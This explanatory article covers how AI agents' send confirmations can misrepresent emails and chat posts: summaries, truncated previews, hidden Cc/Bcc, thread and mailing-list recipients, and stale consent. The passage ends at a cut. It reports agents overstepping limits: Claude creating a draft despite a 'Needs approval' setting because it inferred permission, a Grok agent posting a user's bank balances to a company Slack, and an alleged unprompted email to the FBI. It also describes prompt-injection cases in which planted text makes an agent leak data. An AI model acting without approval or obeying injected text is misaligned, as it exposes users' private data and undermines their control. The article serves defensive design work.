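# When an AI agent sends something other than what its user approved

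## From instruction to delivery: where an approved message can go wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can take actions as well as write answers. With access to someone's accounts, it can search an inbox, edit a shared file, or send email and chat messages in that person's name. Because a sent message is hard to take back, many agents ask the user to confirm before sending one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes this confirmation step as the simplest and most common safeguard on what agents do, and as the main point at which human judgment enters the process.

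User approval only works as a safeguard if the message sent is the one the user thought they were approving. The two can differ even when no attacker is involved and the agent asked properly. The confirmation may have summarised the text, left out a recipient, or named a file without showing its contents. Sometimes a change made after the user approves alters what people receive. Finding out which of these happened requires tracing the message through every stage between the user's request and the recipient's inbox.

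### How an agent sends a message

Suppose Ana asks her agent to send the March budget to her manager, Tom, as a reply in an email thread that includes four other people. Her one-sentence instruction is less specific than what she has in mind, which is a brief covering note with the final version of the spreadsheet, sent only to Tom and kept in the thread so that he can see the earlier discussion.

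A language model produces text and cannot send mail by itself. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software then carries out. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, study one route for such calls, the Model Context Protocol, a standard through which agents invoke external tools such as file systems. Mail accounts can connect in the same way. For Ana's request the model might write this:

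```
send_email(
  to:          ["tom@example.com"],
  cc:          [],
  subject:     "Re: Spring planning",
  body:        "Hi Tom, here is the March budget. Best, Ana",
  attachments: ["March_budget_final.xlsx"],
  thread:      "Spring planning"
)
```

The values after the colons are the call's arguments. Ana dictated hardly any of them, and the model guessed the rest correctly in this example. It found Tom's address, wrote the note, picked one of possibly several spreadsheets with "March" and "budget" in their names, and treated "a reply" as a reply to Tom rather than to everyone on the thread.

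The software that runs the agent now holds the call back and puts a confirmation on the screen. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, this is an approval card that describes the app and the proposed action, with controls that can include denying it, allowing it once or always allowing it. TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* follows the sequence from the user's side. The reporter clicked Details to read the exact email, was happy with it and clicked Allow, and the message reached a work inbox seconds later. The full text was therefore a click away from the card, and a user in more of a hurry could presumably have skipped it. (ChatGPT failed to attach a file in the same trial, so Ana's request would have gone no further there.)

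An agent can also confirm less formally, by asking in the conversation whether it should send the March budget to Tom and writing the tool call only after the user says yes. The user then approves a description of a call that does not exist yet, and the model still has to fill in every argument. If the software instead stops a finished call for approval, the confirmation can show its exact arguments.

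Once Ana approves, the software passes the call's arguments to her mail service. Before delivering the message to Tom, the service may turn group names into lists of addresses, place the message in a conversation, and apply the account's defaults, such as a signature.

### Four versions of one message

By the time Tom opens his mail, Ana's message has existed in four versions.

| Version | Where it exists | In Ana's case |
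|---|---|---|
| Intended message | Ana's mind | A short note and the final March budget, to Tom alone, in the thread |
| Displayed message | The confirmation on her screen | "Send the March budget to Tom?" |
| Approved call | The arguments that the software holds | The `send_email` call above |
| Sent message | The mailbox of everyone who receives it | One email with one spreadsheet, in Tom's inbox |

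All four versions of the message agree here on the details each one includes. Any mismatch must arise between intention and display, between display and call, or between call and delivery.

The gap between intention and display arises when the confirmation proposes something other than what the user wanted. Often the user can see this and refuse, but Hossain and colleagues describe a case where she cannot. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. Hostile instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The request is accurate, but the user would refuse it if she knew the file contained raw invoice rows.

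Between display and call, a message can go wrong because the confirmation omits or misstates an argument. The prompt "Send the March budget to Tom?" can appear before a call that has four more addresses in its `cc` field. Such omissions seem fairly common. When Hossain and colleagues needed a conventional approval prompt as the baseline for an experiment, they used a short description of the action without the exact arguments. Even if Ana knows precisely what she wants and reads such a prompt carefully, she can't notice the discrepancy, because the exact arguments aren't on the screen.

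The gap between call and delivery is the least intuitive, because the result can differ from what Ana expected even when the call runs with exactly the arguments she approved. If the `to` field holds the name of a group, the message goes to whoever belongs to that group when it is sent, and the membership may have changed since she approved it. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this problem stale consent.

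A remedy for one gap may do little for another, so it helps to know which gap let a mismatch through. A card that listed every argument would have shown the four extra addresses but not the raw rows inside report.csv.

### What it means for a confirmation to be faithful

Notation from *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) makes the relation between display and call more exact. The paper is a proposal for agentic browsers, which are web browsers that a language model operates on the user's behalf. In it, *a* is a pending action, θ(*a*) is the action's true parameters, meaning the values that will take effect if it runs, and σ is the description the user sees. The user types an instruction *I* and approves the action if σ looks consistent with what they wanted.

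On their account, current confirmations compute the description as

σ = *f*(ℓ, *m*),

where ℓ is a label from the web page, such as the words on a button, and *m* is text that the model wrote. The true parameters θ(*a*) appear nowhere on the right-hand side, so nothing makes σ change when they do. In one of the paper's examples a user asks to save a bank transfer as a draft. The page's only button reads "Save draft", but pressing it submits a hidden form that transfers 5,000 to a stranger. A confirmation built from the label asks whether to save a draft. The user agrees, and the money moves.

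Irshad and colleagues want the description to be

σ = *g*(θ(*a*), *I*)

instead. Trusted program code reads the parameters of the action that is about to happen and builds the description from those. The instruction *I* comes in so that the display can mark values the user never mentioned, for instance a recipient whose name appears nowhere in the request.

The argument was made about an attacker who controls the page and may have compromised the model, but it also holds without an attacker. A model that misidentifies the spreadsheet it attached will produce a wrong *m* just as a manipulated model will, and the user has no better way to detect the error.

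Messages need a longer θ(*a*) than payments do. In their formal argument, Irshad and colleagues list a verb, a target, a recipient and an amount. The descriptor they build also records the path of any uploaded file but not the body of a message, which is a large omission for an email, though reasonable for a bank transfer. For Ana's call, θ(*a*) has to include every recipient in every field, the subject, the whole body, the attachments and the thread.

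In *What You Approve Is What Executes*, Weng (2026) discusses agents that run commands on a programmer's computer and distinguishes two requirements that the formula σ = *g*(θ(*a*), *I*) combines. The first is truthful rendering, which means that a trusted component computes what the user sees from the action itself, not from the agent's account of it. The second, which Weng calls faithfulness, requires the display to highlight the facts that matter for security, such as where data is going or whether a deletion is permanent.

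A confirmation can satisfy either demand and fail the other. A card that copies Tom's address from the `to` field and ignores `cc` is truthful but incomplete. A summary by the agent that happens to list every recipient and attachment correctly is complete, but nothing guarantees that the next one will be. For messages it seems best to require both. σ is then faithful when program code computes it from θ(*a*) without omitting anything that could change the user's answer. Deciding what could change the answer takes some judgment, since people differ. Ana, for example, cares a great deal about the `cc` line and probably not at all about her signature.

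The body of an email is easier to show the user than the commands Weng deals with, because it is already in words the user can read. A command may be disguised or encoded, and Weng's system has to decode it before it can show the user anything meaningful. The difficulty with messages lies in arguments that only refer to something, such as a group name, a link or a file name.

Even a perfectly faithful σ closes only the gap between display and call. It gives Ana a chance to notice that the agent has misunderstood her, but she may still miss it, and Weng states that the guarantee covers whether the call is presented faithfully, not whether she understands it. The software cannot check the call against her intention either, because the *I* in the formula is what she typed, and she typed neither "only Tom" nor "the final version". Even when the confirmation is rendered from the call and the approval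 is bound to that exact call, the mail service still determines what a group name stands for.

### Sends that nobody confirmed

A message that differs from what its user approved is a separate problem from a message that no user approved. In the second case, there is no displayed message whose accuracy could be checked. For example, a Reddit user reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from a connected Gmail account without being prompted. According to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026), there is no independent evidence for this claim.

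Whether an agent asks before acting depends in large part on its settings. On a help page, OpenAI lists permission levels for ChatGPT from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions" and warns that under the loosest level, supported actions "may run without another confirmation". A user who chooses that level approves a category of actions in advance without approving any particular message.

Users cannot always tell which kind of system they have. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. They connected chatbots to a test Gmail account and asked them to draft and send an email. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to turn this off. OpenAI's looser levels suggest this has since changed or varies between accounts. ChatGPT's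 agent mode, in which the model operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking.

Claude's behaviour was harder to classify. With the permission for creating drafts set to "Needs approval", it created a draft without asking, and the logged request was tagged as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic, Claude's developer. Creating a draft without approval is much less serious than sending an email without it, but a user with that setting had every reason to expect Claude to ask first.

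### The authorization-execution gap

Sending a message that differs from what the user approved is one example of the authorization-execution gap. In *The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) define this gap as the divergence between what a person means to authorize and what an agent ends up doing. They trace it through five transitions: the person delegates a task, the agent interprets it, the agent executes it, one agent may hand over to another, and the work ends.

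In the paper's running example, Alice asks for an economy ticket from New York to Boston tomorrow morning for under $250. A planning agent keeps to the morning and forwards an 8:00 itinerary. A ranking agent keeps to economy class and selects a ticket listed at $235. A booking service then adds $28 in taxes and seat fees. It checks that the seat is available and the payment goes through, but it doesn't check the total against Alice's limit. She pays $263, although each step looked acceptable by itself.

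Wu and colleagues attribute such outcomes to three sources. The first is incomplete instructions, as when Alice didn't say whether her limit applied to the listed fare or the final charge. The second is outside content that an agent mistakes for the user's wishes, as when it treats a booking site's banner for a business-class upgrade as Alice's preference. The third is constraints that get lost when one agent hands work to another. The main risk in Ana's request is the first, because "send Tom the March budget" leaves open who else may see it and which file counts as the budget.

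The concept applies whether or not anyone approved the action, and none of the five transitions is a request for confirmation. But it excludes what Wu and colleagues call pure capability failure, in which the authorization is intact and the agent interprets or plans badly, or chooses the wrong tool. An agent that misreads a clear instruction and attaches the February budget might fall outside their definition, though the result is the same for Ana, whose confirmation reads "Send the budget to Tom?"

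A related paper, *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026), divides the goal of intent-to-execution integrity into four conditions, one each for an agent's tools, the instructions it follows, the data it passes along and the judgments it makes. An agent violates the condition on instructions if it is asked to summarise an email and instead obeys a line in the email about forwarding all files to a stranger. None of the four conditions covers what the user sees when approving an action.

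## What the confirmation shows of the message text

Many confirmations show something shorter than the body of the email, so the user approves wording that is not on the screen.

Ana's covering note in the earlier example was too brief to lose much. Suppose instead that the agent has read the thread and writes this:

> Hi Tom, here is the March budget. It comes to $48,200, about 6% over plan, though two supplier invoices are still missing. I can cut the travel line by Friday if you need it. Best, Ana

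Ana didn't dictate any of it. She would probably be happy for Tom to have the total, but she may not intend to cut the travel budget by Friday. Whether she finds out in time depends on where the confirmation gets its text.

### Three sources of confirmation text

The model can write the confirmation text, a developer can write it in advance with slots for some of the values, or the software can display the arguments of the tool call.

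| Source of the text | What Ana would see | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-written summary | "Send Tom a short note with the March budget?" | The total, the overrun, the missing invoices and the travel offer |
| Developer's template | "Send an email to tom@example.com with the subject 'Re: Spring planning'?" | The whole note and the attachment |
| Full arguments | Every field of the call, including the whole note | The contents of the spreadsheet and anything the mail service adds, such as a signature |

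The summary sounds the most natural of the three, and nothing in it is false. But nothing ensures that it matches the call, which is why Irshad and colleagues objected to model-written descriptions. The model may base the summary on Ana's request rather than on the note it wrote. The summary would then sound right to her even if the note differed from her request, which is when she most needs to see the difference.

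A template takes its values from the call, so it cannot misstate Tom's address. It also omits the same things every time. If the developer left out the body, the card will never show the body of an email sent through that tool, and a user can at least learn this. Whoever writes the template decides how much it shows. Spring AI Community's *Human-in-the-Loop Approval*, the documentation of an open-source developer group, gives the example "Run tool '{toolName}' with arguments {args}?", in which the second slot holds all the arguments. At the other extreme, MUI, which makes interface components for programmers, illustrates its confirmation card with the fixed question "Are you sure you want to delete all files?" That question has no slots, so it would stay the same whichever files were about to be deleted.

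The fixed part of a template can also be uninformative. Microsoft lets developers of plugins for its Copilot assistant write the confirmation text, and advises them to indicate what the function does. If they write nothing, Copilot uses the function's general description. For an email tool, that might be "Sends an email on behalf of the user", which applies to every email the tool sends.

Only the full arguments contain the offer about the travel line, though they can be hard to read.

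### How often summaries omit or overstate

A summary of Ana's note could describe its topic fairly and still misrepresent what it says. "Tells Tom the budget is 6% over plan" doesn't mention the missing invoices, so the overrun looks settled. "Offers to look at travel costs" leaves out the date, so Ana would approve a weaker commitment than the one Tom receives.

Research on summaries of longer texts suggests that both kinds of error are common enough to matter. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. It looked for conclusions that had become broader in the summary, such as a result about one study's participants turned into a claim about people in general, or a finding turned into a recommendation. Most of the models did this even when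 the prompt asked for accuracy. For DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, the rate ranged from 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

*A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs for Medical Text Summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025) reports much lower rates. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from model-written notes of medical consultations, produced under 18 combinations of prompts and workflows. Hallucinations, meaning content that the consultation did not support, occurred at a rate of 1.47%, and omissions at 3.45%. The rates differ partly because the studies use different units of counting. Even if only one or two per cent of sentences contain an error, a good share of long documents can contain at least one.

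Neither study tested descriptions of a pending email, and the 3.45% omission rate in particular is a poor guide to them. A clinical note has room for most of what was said, but a confirmation often has only one line. A ten-word confirmation of a 250-word email must leave out nearly everything, however good the model is. For a message as short as Ana's, the model could keep every detail, so 3.45% may be too high.

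The finding on overstatement seems more relevant, because dropping "though two supplier invoices are still missing" is the same kind of change as dropping the limits of a scientific result. Short source texts can also be summarized wrongly. In December 2024, Apple's automatic phone notification summaries condensed BBC news alerts into a false statement that a murder suspect had shot himself, and Apple suspended the summaries for news apps the following month. The models in all these cases are now old, and current ones probably make fewer such errors, but I still expect the size of the space to matter more than the quality of the model.

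### Text that is cut, folded or encoded

Showing the model's actual words avoids these errors, but an interface can still hide part of them. The simplest way is to cut the text after a fixed number of characters. English prose averages roughly six characters per word, counting the space, so a 250-word email runs to about 1,500 characters. A 200-character preview then shows

200 / (250 × 6) ≈ 13%

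of the message, or about 33 words. The other 217 words go out unseen. Raising the limit to 1,000 characters still hides a third.

The share also flatters the preview, because the opening of an email tends to be a greeting and some context, while requests and promises often come later. Ana's note is only 184 characters long and would fit in full. With an 80-character limit, though, she would see this:

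> Hi Tom, here is the March budget. It comes to $48,200, about 6% over plan, thoug…

The preview cuts off just before the mention of the missing invoices and omits the travel offer. The ellipsis at least shows her that there is more to read. A preview that stops at the end of a sentence with no such mark looks like a complete message.

A collapsed section hides more text than a preview does, but the user can open it. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends this arrangement in its guidelines for interface designers, Cloudscape Design System's *User authorized actions* (2025). The dialog has a title and an optional short description, and parameters can go into an expandable section to keep the dialog compact. However, if a command typed into a computer is too long for the title, it should appear in full in the body of the dialog so that the user can check what will run.

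Both rules could apply to an email. Its body is technically a parameter, which would put it in the expandable section. But for the person approving the email, the body is what will "run", so the reasoning about commands applies too. Cloudscape's guidelines let designers show important values outside the expandable section, and their example of a software release does this with the service, version and stage. A designer could therefore follow the guidelines and still put the email's full text on the card.

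Raw arguments have the opposite defect, since everything is there and much of it is hard to read. Agent software usually passes arguments around as JSON, a text format for structured data that marks line breaks and quotation marks with backslashes. In Mistral AI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the French developer's guide to approvals, the arguments of a pending call arrive as one piece of JSON packed inside another, which doubles some of the backslashes. In that form, the start of Ana's email would look like this:

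```
"arguments": "{\"to\": [\"tom@example.com\"], \"cc\": [],
  \"subject\": \"Re: Spring planning\",
  \"body\": \"Hi Tom,\\n\\nHere is the March budget. It comes to $48,200 ..."
```

A programmer can read this without much trouble, but most people would look for a familiar word or two and click to approve. Some mail services also accept the whole message in an encoding meant for machines, in which "Hi Tom," becomes `SGkgVG9tLA==`. If the confirmation displayed that argument exactly as it stood in the call, Ana would see the whole message but couldn't read it.

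Turning the arguments into normal formatted text solves that problem and introduces another one. Suppose the note contains a link, which the model writes as

```
[March budget](https://files.example.com/d/9f2?access=edit)
```

Once the software formats the link, Ana sees only the words "March budget", underlined. This hides the address, which included a hint that anyone who opens the link may be able to edit the file. On a computer she could hover over the link to see the address, but not on a phone. The easiest fix is to print the address beside the link. Many emails also carry both a formatted and a plain-text version of the body, and the recipient's mail program displays one of them. If the tool takes the two versions as separate arguments and the confirmation shows only one, the user can't check the other.

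### What specifications ask for

The most widely relevant rule about showing message text is in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that covers tool calls. Under it, applications should ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and should "show tool inputs to the user before calling the server". The stated purpose is to prevent malicious or accidental data leaks. The rule is a "SHOULD", which in technical standards marks a recommendation that developers may set aside for a good reason, rather than a "MUST", which marks a requirement.

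For Ana's email, the tool inputs are the arguments, so an application that follows the recommendation would show her the note. But the protocol does not require any particular way of interacting with the user, and its wording does not rule out showing the note in a collapsed panel or as raw JSON.

A Model Context Protocol document on client security sets a stricter rule for applications that let users install a local server with one click. The application must show the exact command "without truncation", along with all its arguments. The stricter rule is understandable, since a malicious installation command can take over a computer, which an unwanted sentence in an email can't do. But it shows that a requirement to display the full text is practical to write, and it would be simple to extend to messages.

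Vendors' advice is not binding, but it goes further than the protocol in some respects. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that review becomes a formality when reviewers see only the proposed action, without the data behind it or its possible consequences. It recommends storing the full context and presenting it so that the key factors stand out. Workato, which sells workplace automation, advises developers in *User confirmation* to check that the screen shows values a person can read, not internal codes.

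### What products display

An email draft with a Send button comes closest to a confirmation that cannot misdescribe the body, because the user works on the email itself rather than a description of it. Microsoft offers this in Copilot Chat, where the user can ask for an email, revise the draft in place and send it. According to itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a repost of a Microsoft notice, users can change the content and the recipients before sending from the chat. In August, Microsoft (2026) announced a phone version that shows an Outlook draft in the chat and lets the user open it in Outlook to edit and send it.

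Microsoft uses a more conventional prompt for plugins made by other developers. Unless an operation only retrieves data, Copilot shows the user the data it is about to send and asks them to allow or decline. A vague template is therefore much less harmful, because the user sees the data alongside the developer's text or the function description that replaces it.

Workato's confirmation step also lists the action and the parameter values that the agent has prepared, and the user can correct them. The company's reason is that models fill in plausible but wrong values. If a user has mentioned two support tickets, for example, the agent may update the wrong one. Workato recommends that the agent also present a readable summary beforehand, which the user can check against the values.

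Glean, which sells an AI assistant for searching and acting on company data, may show users more of each email when they approve several at once than when they approve only one. Glean's *Human-in-the-loop confirmations for write tools* describes a confirmation panel with the target app, the specific record if known, and a short description of the plan. For some tools, clicking Allow then opens an editable preview. Google and Microsoft tools that create emails have no such preview, so Allow runs them directly. Glean suggests editing the result in the target app, which is possible only if the email is still a draft. When one request produces several actions, Glean groups them on a review page where each card typically includes the full message text.

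ChatGPT shows the exact email behind the Details button, which TechRadar's reporter clicked. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, written for people who build and test their own tools, tells them to review the input of any write action carefully. It also describes a control that expands to show the full JSON, where developers can see every argument in a format that suits them better than it would suit Ana.

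Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* explains when Claude asks for approval but not what it shows the user. By default, Claude asks before it sends, replies to or forwards a Gmail message. Another version of the page adds that this default applies outside Auto mode. (A separate Anthropic page says the Gmail connector cannot send at all, so one of the two is presumably out of date.) Google's documentation also focuses on whether the agent asks. *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* tells users to review each task and confirm or decline it, with a "Confirm all" button for the whole list. *Introducing Gemini Spark* describes Google's always-on agent as designed to ask before it sends emails.

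Some platforms leave it entirely to the application's developer to decide what the user sees. Mistral AI's interface pauses the tool call and returns its name and arguments to the application, and AWS's Bedrock Agents service does much the same with the function name and parameter values. Mistral AI's sample program prints the arguments in full before asking for a yes or no, but a developer could replace that line with "Send email?" and the platform would still accept the approval.

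| Product | Does the documentation put the message text on screen before the final click? |
|---|---|
| Copilot Chat email drafts (Microsoft) | Yes, as an editable draft |
| Copilot plugins (Microsoft) | Yes, as data to be sent |
| Workato | Yes, as parameter values |
| Glean, grouped actions | Typically |
| Glean, one email through a Google or Microsoft tool | No, only a short description |
| ChatGPT developer mode (OpenAI) | Available if the user expands the details |
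| Claude with Gmail (Anthropic) | Not specified |
| Mistral AI and Bedrock Agents (AWS) | The application's developer decides |

These entries are based on documentation, and a product may show more or less than its help page implies. They cover only the message body, not the recipients.

### When a summary is useful

There are good reasons not to show the user the full text of every message. A 250-word email fills more than one screen on many phones, and the buttons may be below the text or cover part of it. If an agent has prepared twenty such emails, the user has 5,000 words to read. A short summary of each email would help the user decide which to open, provided that pressing "Approve all" without opening any does not become the easiest option.

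The problem is worse when the confirmation is spoken. Apple's Siri traditionally confirmed a text message by reading it back, so the user heard the exact words. MacRumors noted that this becomes a nuisance in a long conversation, and iOS 16 added a setting to skip it. At a normal speaking rate of about 150 words per minute, a 250-word email takes 100 seconds to read aloud, and the listener can't glance back at an earlier sentence. A driver who wants to send a long email may have no practical option other than hearing a summary or waiting.

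A summary is safest when it supplements the full text. Where it has to stand in for the text for a while, it should keep whatever could make the user refuse:

- promises and offers, with who will do what and by when
- amounts, dates and names, exactly as the message gives them
- qualifications, attached to the claims they limit
- requests, refusals, apologies and admissions
- the real addresses of any links

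The model should write the summary from the final body, not from the conversation that led to it, and write a new one if the body changes. The interface should label it as a summary and let the user get the exact message with a tap or by saying "read it all". Ordinary program code can flag any number, date or link in the body that is missing from the summary. It would easily catch a missing "$48,200", but it can't as reliably recognise that "I can cut the travel line" is an offer.

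A summary of Ana's note that met these conditions might read: "Tells Tom the budget is $48,200, about 6% over plan with two invoices missing, and offers to cut travel by Friday if needed." The summary is 23 words and the note is 36, so for an email this short, the confirmation may as well show the note.

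## Recipients the user does not see

A confirmation can show Ana every word of her note and still mislead her about who will read it. Her offer to cut the travel line would be unremarkable to Tom but less welcome to the four other people on the thread, especially if one of them has a trip booked.

### How email decides who receives a message

Email lists a message's recipients in two places. One is the header, the block of lines at the top of the message that holds the subject, the date and the names people see. *Internet Message Format* (Resnick, 2008), the technical standard for the header, gives it three fields for recipients. "To" is for the main recipients, "Cc" is for others who should get a copy even if the content isn't directed at them, and "Bcc" is for people whose addresses the other recipients should not see.

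The other place is the envelope, which mail servers use for delivery. *SMTP* (Klensin, 2008), the standard for passing mail between servers, separates the envelope, which contains one or more recipient addresses, from the content, which consists of the header and the body. The postal service handles a paper letter in much the same way, reading the envelope and ignoring the greeting inside.

If the agent added a blind copy of Ana's email for Lee in accounts, the two lists might look like this:

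```
Envelope, which the mail servers use
  RCPT TO:<tom@example.com>
  RCPT TO:<lee@example.com>

Header, which Tom sees
  From:    Ana Silva <ana@example.com>
  To:      Tom Reed <tom@example.com>
  Subject: Re: Spring planning
```

Two people receive the message and the header names one of them. Nothing has malfunctioned, because blind copies are supposed to work like this.

Resnick describes three ways for mail software to handle the Bcc line. It can delete the line from everyone's copy, so that even Lee's copy doesn't mention Lee. It can delete the line for Tom and leave it in a separate copy for Lee. Or it can send an empty Bcc line, which tells the recipients that somebody got a blind copy without telling them who. The choice belongs to the software, so Ana can't predict from the standard what Tom and Lee will be able to work out. (Both standards are old, and the IETF's *Revision of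 core Email specifications (emailcore)*, a page from the body that maintains them, listed replacements awaiting publication in spring 2026.)

An agent's tool call normally has separate arguments for To, Cc and Bcc, and the mail service builds the header and the envelope from them. A confirmation therefore has to show all three. If four colleagues are in `cc`, a card that reads "To: tom@example.com" is accurate but shows only one of the five recipients. Ana can't tell that anyone is missing, because the card would look the same if the message had no Cc.

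Even developers who are trying to prevent emails to the wrong people can make this omission. Nylas, a company that sells a programming interface for email, publishes sample code for this purpose. The code checks every address in `to`, `cc` and `bcc` against a list of approved domains (the part of an address after the @ sign). It also has a dry-run mode, which reports where a message would have gone without sending it, so that a person can check. But the report lists only the addresses in the `to` field. Nylas advises developers to log at least 14 days of dry runs and audit the recipients by hand before an agent goes live. A developer who used the sample as written could complete that audit without seeing any Cc or Bcc recipients.

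### Recipients inherited from a thread

Ana asked for a reply, but an email reply can go to different sets of people. Under Resnick's rules, it goes by default to the address in the original message's "From" field, or to the "Reply-To" address if the author set one. People often want to copy everyone else on the original message, and the standard allows those addresses in the reply's Cc field. It leaves the behaviour of automatic reply commands to each mail program.

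On the "Spring planning" thread, a reply to Tom reaches one person and a reply to all reaches five. Whether a confirmation can show the difference depends on how the tool takes its instructions. If the model has to list the addresses itself, the four colleagues appear in `cc`, and a display of the full arguments includes them. But a tool can also leave the addresses to the mail service:

```
reply(
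  thread:    "Spring planning",
  reply_all: true,
  body:      "Hi Tom, here is the March budget. ..."
)
```

This call contains no addresses. A confirmation that printed every argument exactly would show Ana "reply_all: true". She would have to remember who was on the thread, and she could miss anyone a colleague had added since she last looked. The software has to look up the recipients and show her the list instead.

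An ordinary reply can also reach more people than it appears to. Some mailing lists set the Reply-To field of every message to the list's address, so that discussion stays on the list. If Tom wrote to Ana through such a list and an agent replies to his email in the standard way, the budget goes to every member.

Nylas recommends that software take the recipients of a reply from the From and Reply-To fields of the source message and ignore any addresses the model supplies. This defends well against invented addresses and against instructions an attacker has planted in an email. It would not be enough for Ana, because the budget would go to her colleague Priya if Priya wrote the latest message on the thread, or to a whole list if the Reply-To field held a list address. The rule guarantees that the recipient has some connection to the conversation, but not that it is the person Ana meant.

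### A familiar name on the wrong address

In Resnick's standard, an individual recipient is written as an optional display name followed by an address in angle brackets, as in `Tom Reed <tom@example.com>`. The address determines where the message goes, and the sender's software can put anything in the display name.

Confirmations tend to show the label rather than the address because the label is easier to read. Honeytrail is a small product that drafts emails and LinkedIn messages for its users, and its documentation page *Approvals* lists what each approval card shows. The recipient appears as a name, a company and a profile picture, and the list doesn't mention an address. The company and picture would help Ana tell her manager, Tom Reed, from another Tom Reed who works for a supplier. They wouldn't help if the card showed the right Tom but the tool call contained the address of an old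 personal account of his, or one the model had made up. Nylas's list of ways an agent can email the wrong person starts with invented addresses.

Printing the address beside the name would help, but only if Ana knows whether Tom's address is `tom@example.com` or `t.reed@example.com`. Many people have never looked at their manager's address, because their mail program fills it in. Ordinary program code can check the address against her contacts and past mail. The result may be more useful to her than the address itself, because most people would stop if they saw "You have never written to this address."

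Similar names cause the same trouble in chat services, where the user often sees only a channel's name. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes posts by Shane Mac, a technology founder and investor, describing such an incident. His agent, a Grok Bot from Elon Musk's AI company, had posted his personal bank balances and a detailed breakdown of his expenses to his company's Slack, a workplace chat service, under his name. Mac wrote to it afterwards, "That's literally my bank balance to our whole team?"

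*Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) gives a second-hand but fuller account of the cause. Mac had set up a personal "CFO" agent with read-only access to his bank accounts. He told it to send a monthly report only to him, in "My Personal Exec Team", a chat he shared with his agents. The agent instead posted the first report in a company Slack channel called "Exec-team". It could post there because Mac had connected his work Slack to one of his agents, and all of them shared connections. He heard about the post from his head of product, who assumed that Mac had meant to share the company's bank balance.

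Neither account mentions a confirmation. According to xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, the documentation for Grok Bot, when an action needs approval, the conversation shows the proposed operation and its inputs. Users can also write rules that let some actions through automatically. If nobody answers an approval request from scheduled work, the request expires after about ten minutes and the action does not run. If Mac's agent worked this way at the time, the post would not have gone out if he had overlooked a request. Most likely, the agent never asked him.

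A confirmation might not have saved him anyway. "Post the monthly financial audit to Exec Team?" would have looked right to a man who had just created a chat with nearly that name. Showing the raw arguments might have been no better, since Slack's programming interface identifies channels by codes that mean nothing to a reader. To be of use, the confirmation had to name the service and the audience, along the lines of "Post to #exec-team in your company's Slack, where 9 colleagues can read it". (The 9 is made up.)

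The name was ambiguous only because the agent could reach both places. xAI warns that all of a user's Bots share one cloud computer, including its files and logged-in sessions, and tells users not to treat separate Bots as a security boundary. Someone who connects a work chat to one Bot may not realise that their household finance Bot can now post there too. Each new connection also adds names that can match existing ones, so a label that used to be clear can become ambiguous.

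### One entry, forty recipients

An email can address a group in two ways. The sender's software can list the group in the header as a name, a colon and the individual addresses. Resnick notes that the list after the colon may be empty, which tells recipients that the message went to a named group without revealing who is in it. The more familiar way is to give the group its own address, such as `budget-team@example.com`, and have a server forward the message to each member.

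A mailing list's address looks exactly like a person's. Under Klensin's standard, only the host named after the @ sign may interpret the part before it, so no other system can tell from "budget-team" whether the address is one person's mailbox or a list of a thousand people. A confirmation built from the call can't show this either, because the call contains only the address and the list's membership is stored elsewhere.

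Suppose Tom's last message reached Ana through the budget team's list, and the agent replies to the list. The card on her screen reads "To: Budget team". Two of the list's 40 members, a consultant and an account manager at a supplier, use addresses outside the company.

| | People |
|---|---|
| Entries on the card | 1 |
| Recipients Ana intended | 1 |
| Recipients who get the email | 40 |
| Recipients she did not intend | 39 |
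| Of those, outside the company | 2 |

Ana may well notice that "Budget team" is not "Tom". But she might assume it means the three people Tom usually does the budget with, and approve. If she does, the supplier's account manager learns that Ana's company is 6% over plan and has lost track of two supplier invoices.

Some interfaces expand a group partway, into something like "Tom Reed, Priya Shah, Sam Cole and 37 others". That reveals the size of the audience, which is most of what Ana needs. It is a poor way to reveal the outsiders. If the software picks three of the 40 names at random, the chance that neither outsider is among them is

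(38/40) × (37/39) × (36/38) ≈ 85%.

With ten names, it is still about 56%. The software therefore has to look for the outsiders and put them first.

A count can also mislead, because one list can contain another. A directory might show 12 members for the budget list when these are 11 people and a second list of 29. Ana needs the number of people on the budget list and every list inside it, with each person counted once. If the software cannot read the membership of a list, which is likely when another organisation runs it, it should display "number of people unknown". Even a correct count can be out of date by the time the message is sent, since members can join after the count is displayed.

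Lists also get past some of the automatic checks that back up a confirmation. Nylas's domain check looks only at what follows the last @ in each address. If `example.com` is an approved domain, `budget-team@example.com` passes, and the consultant and the supplier get the email. Nylas acknowledges that an approved-domain list cannot catch the wrong person at the right domain. This failure is worse, because the consultant and the supplier are at domains the check is meant to exclude. To catch them, the check would have to run on the addresses of the list's members.

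### One message or several

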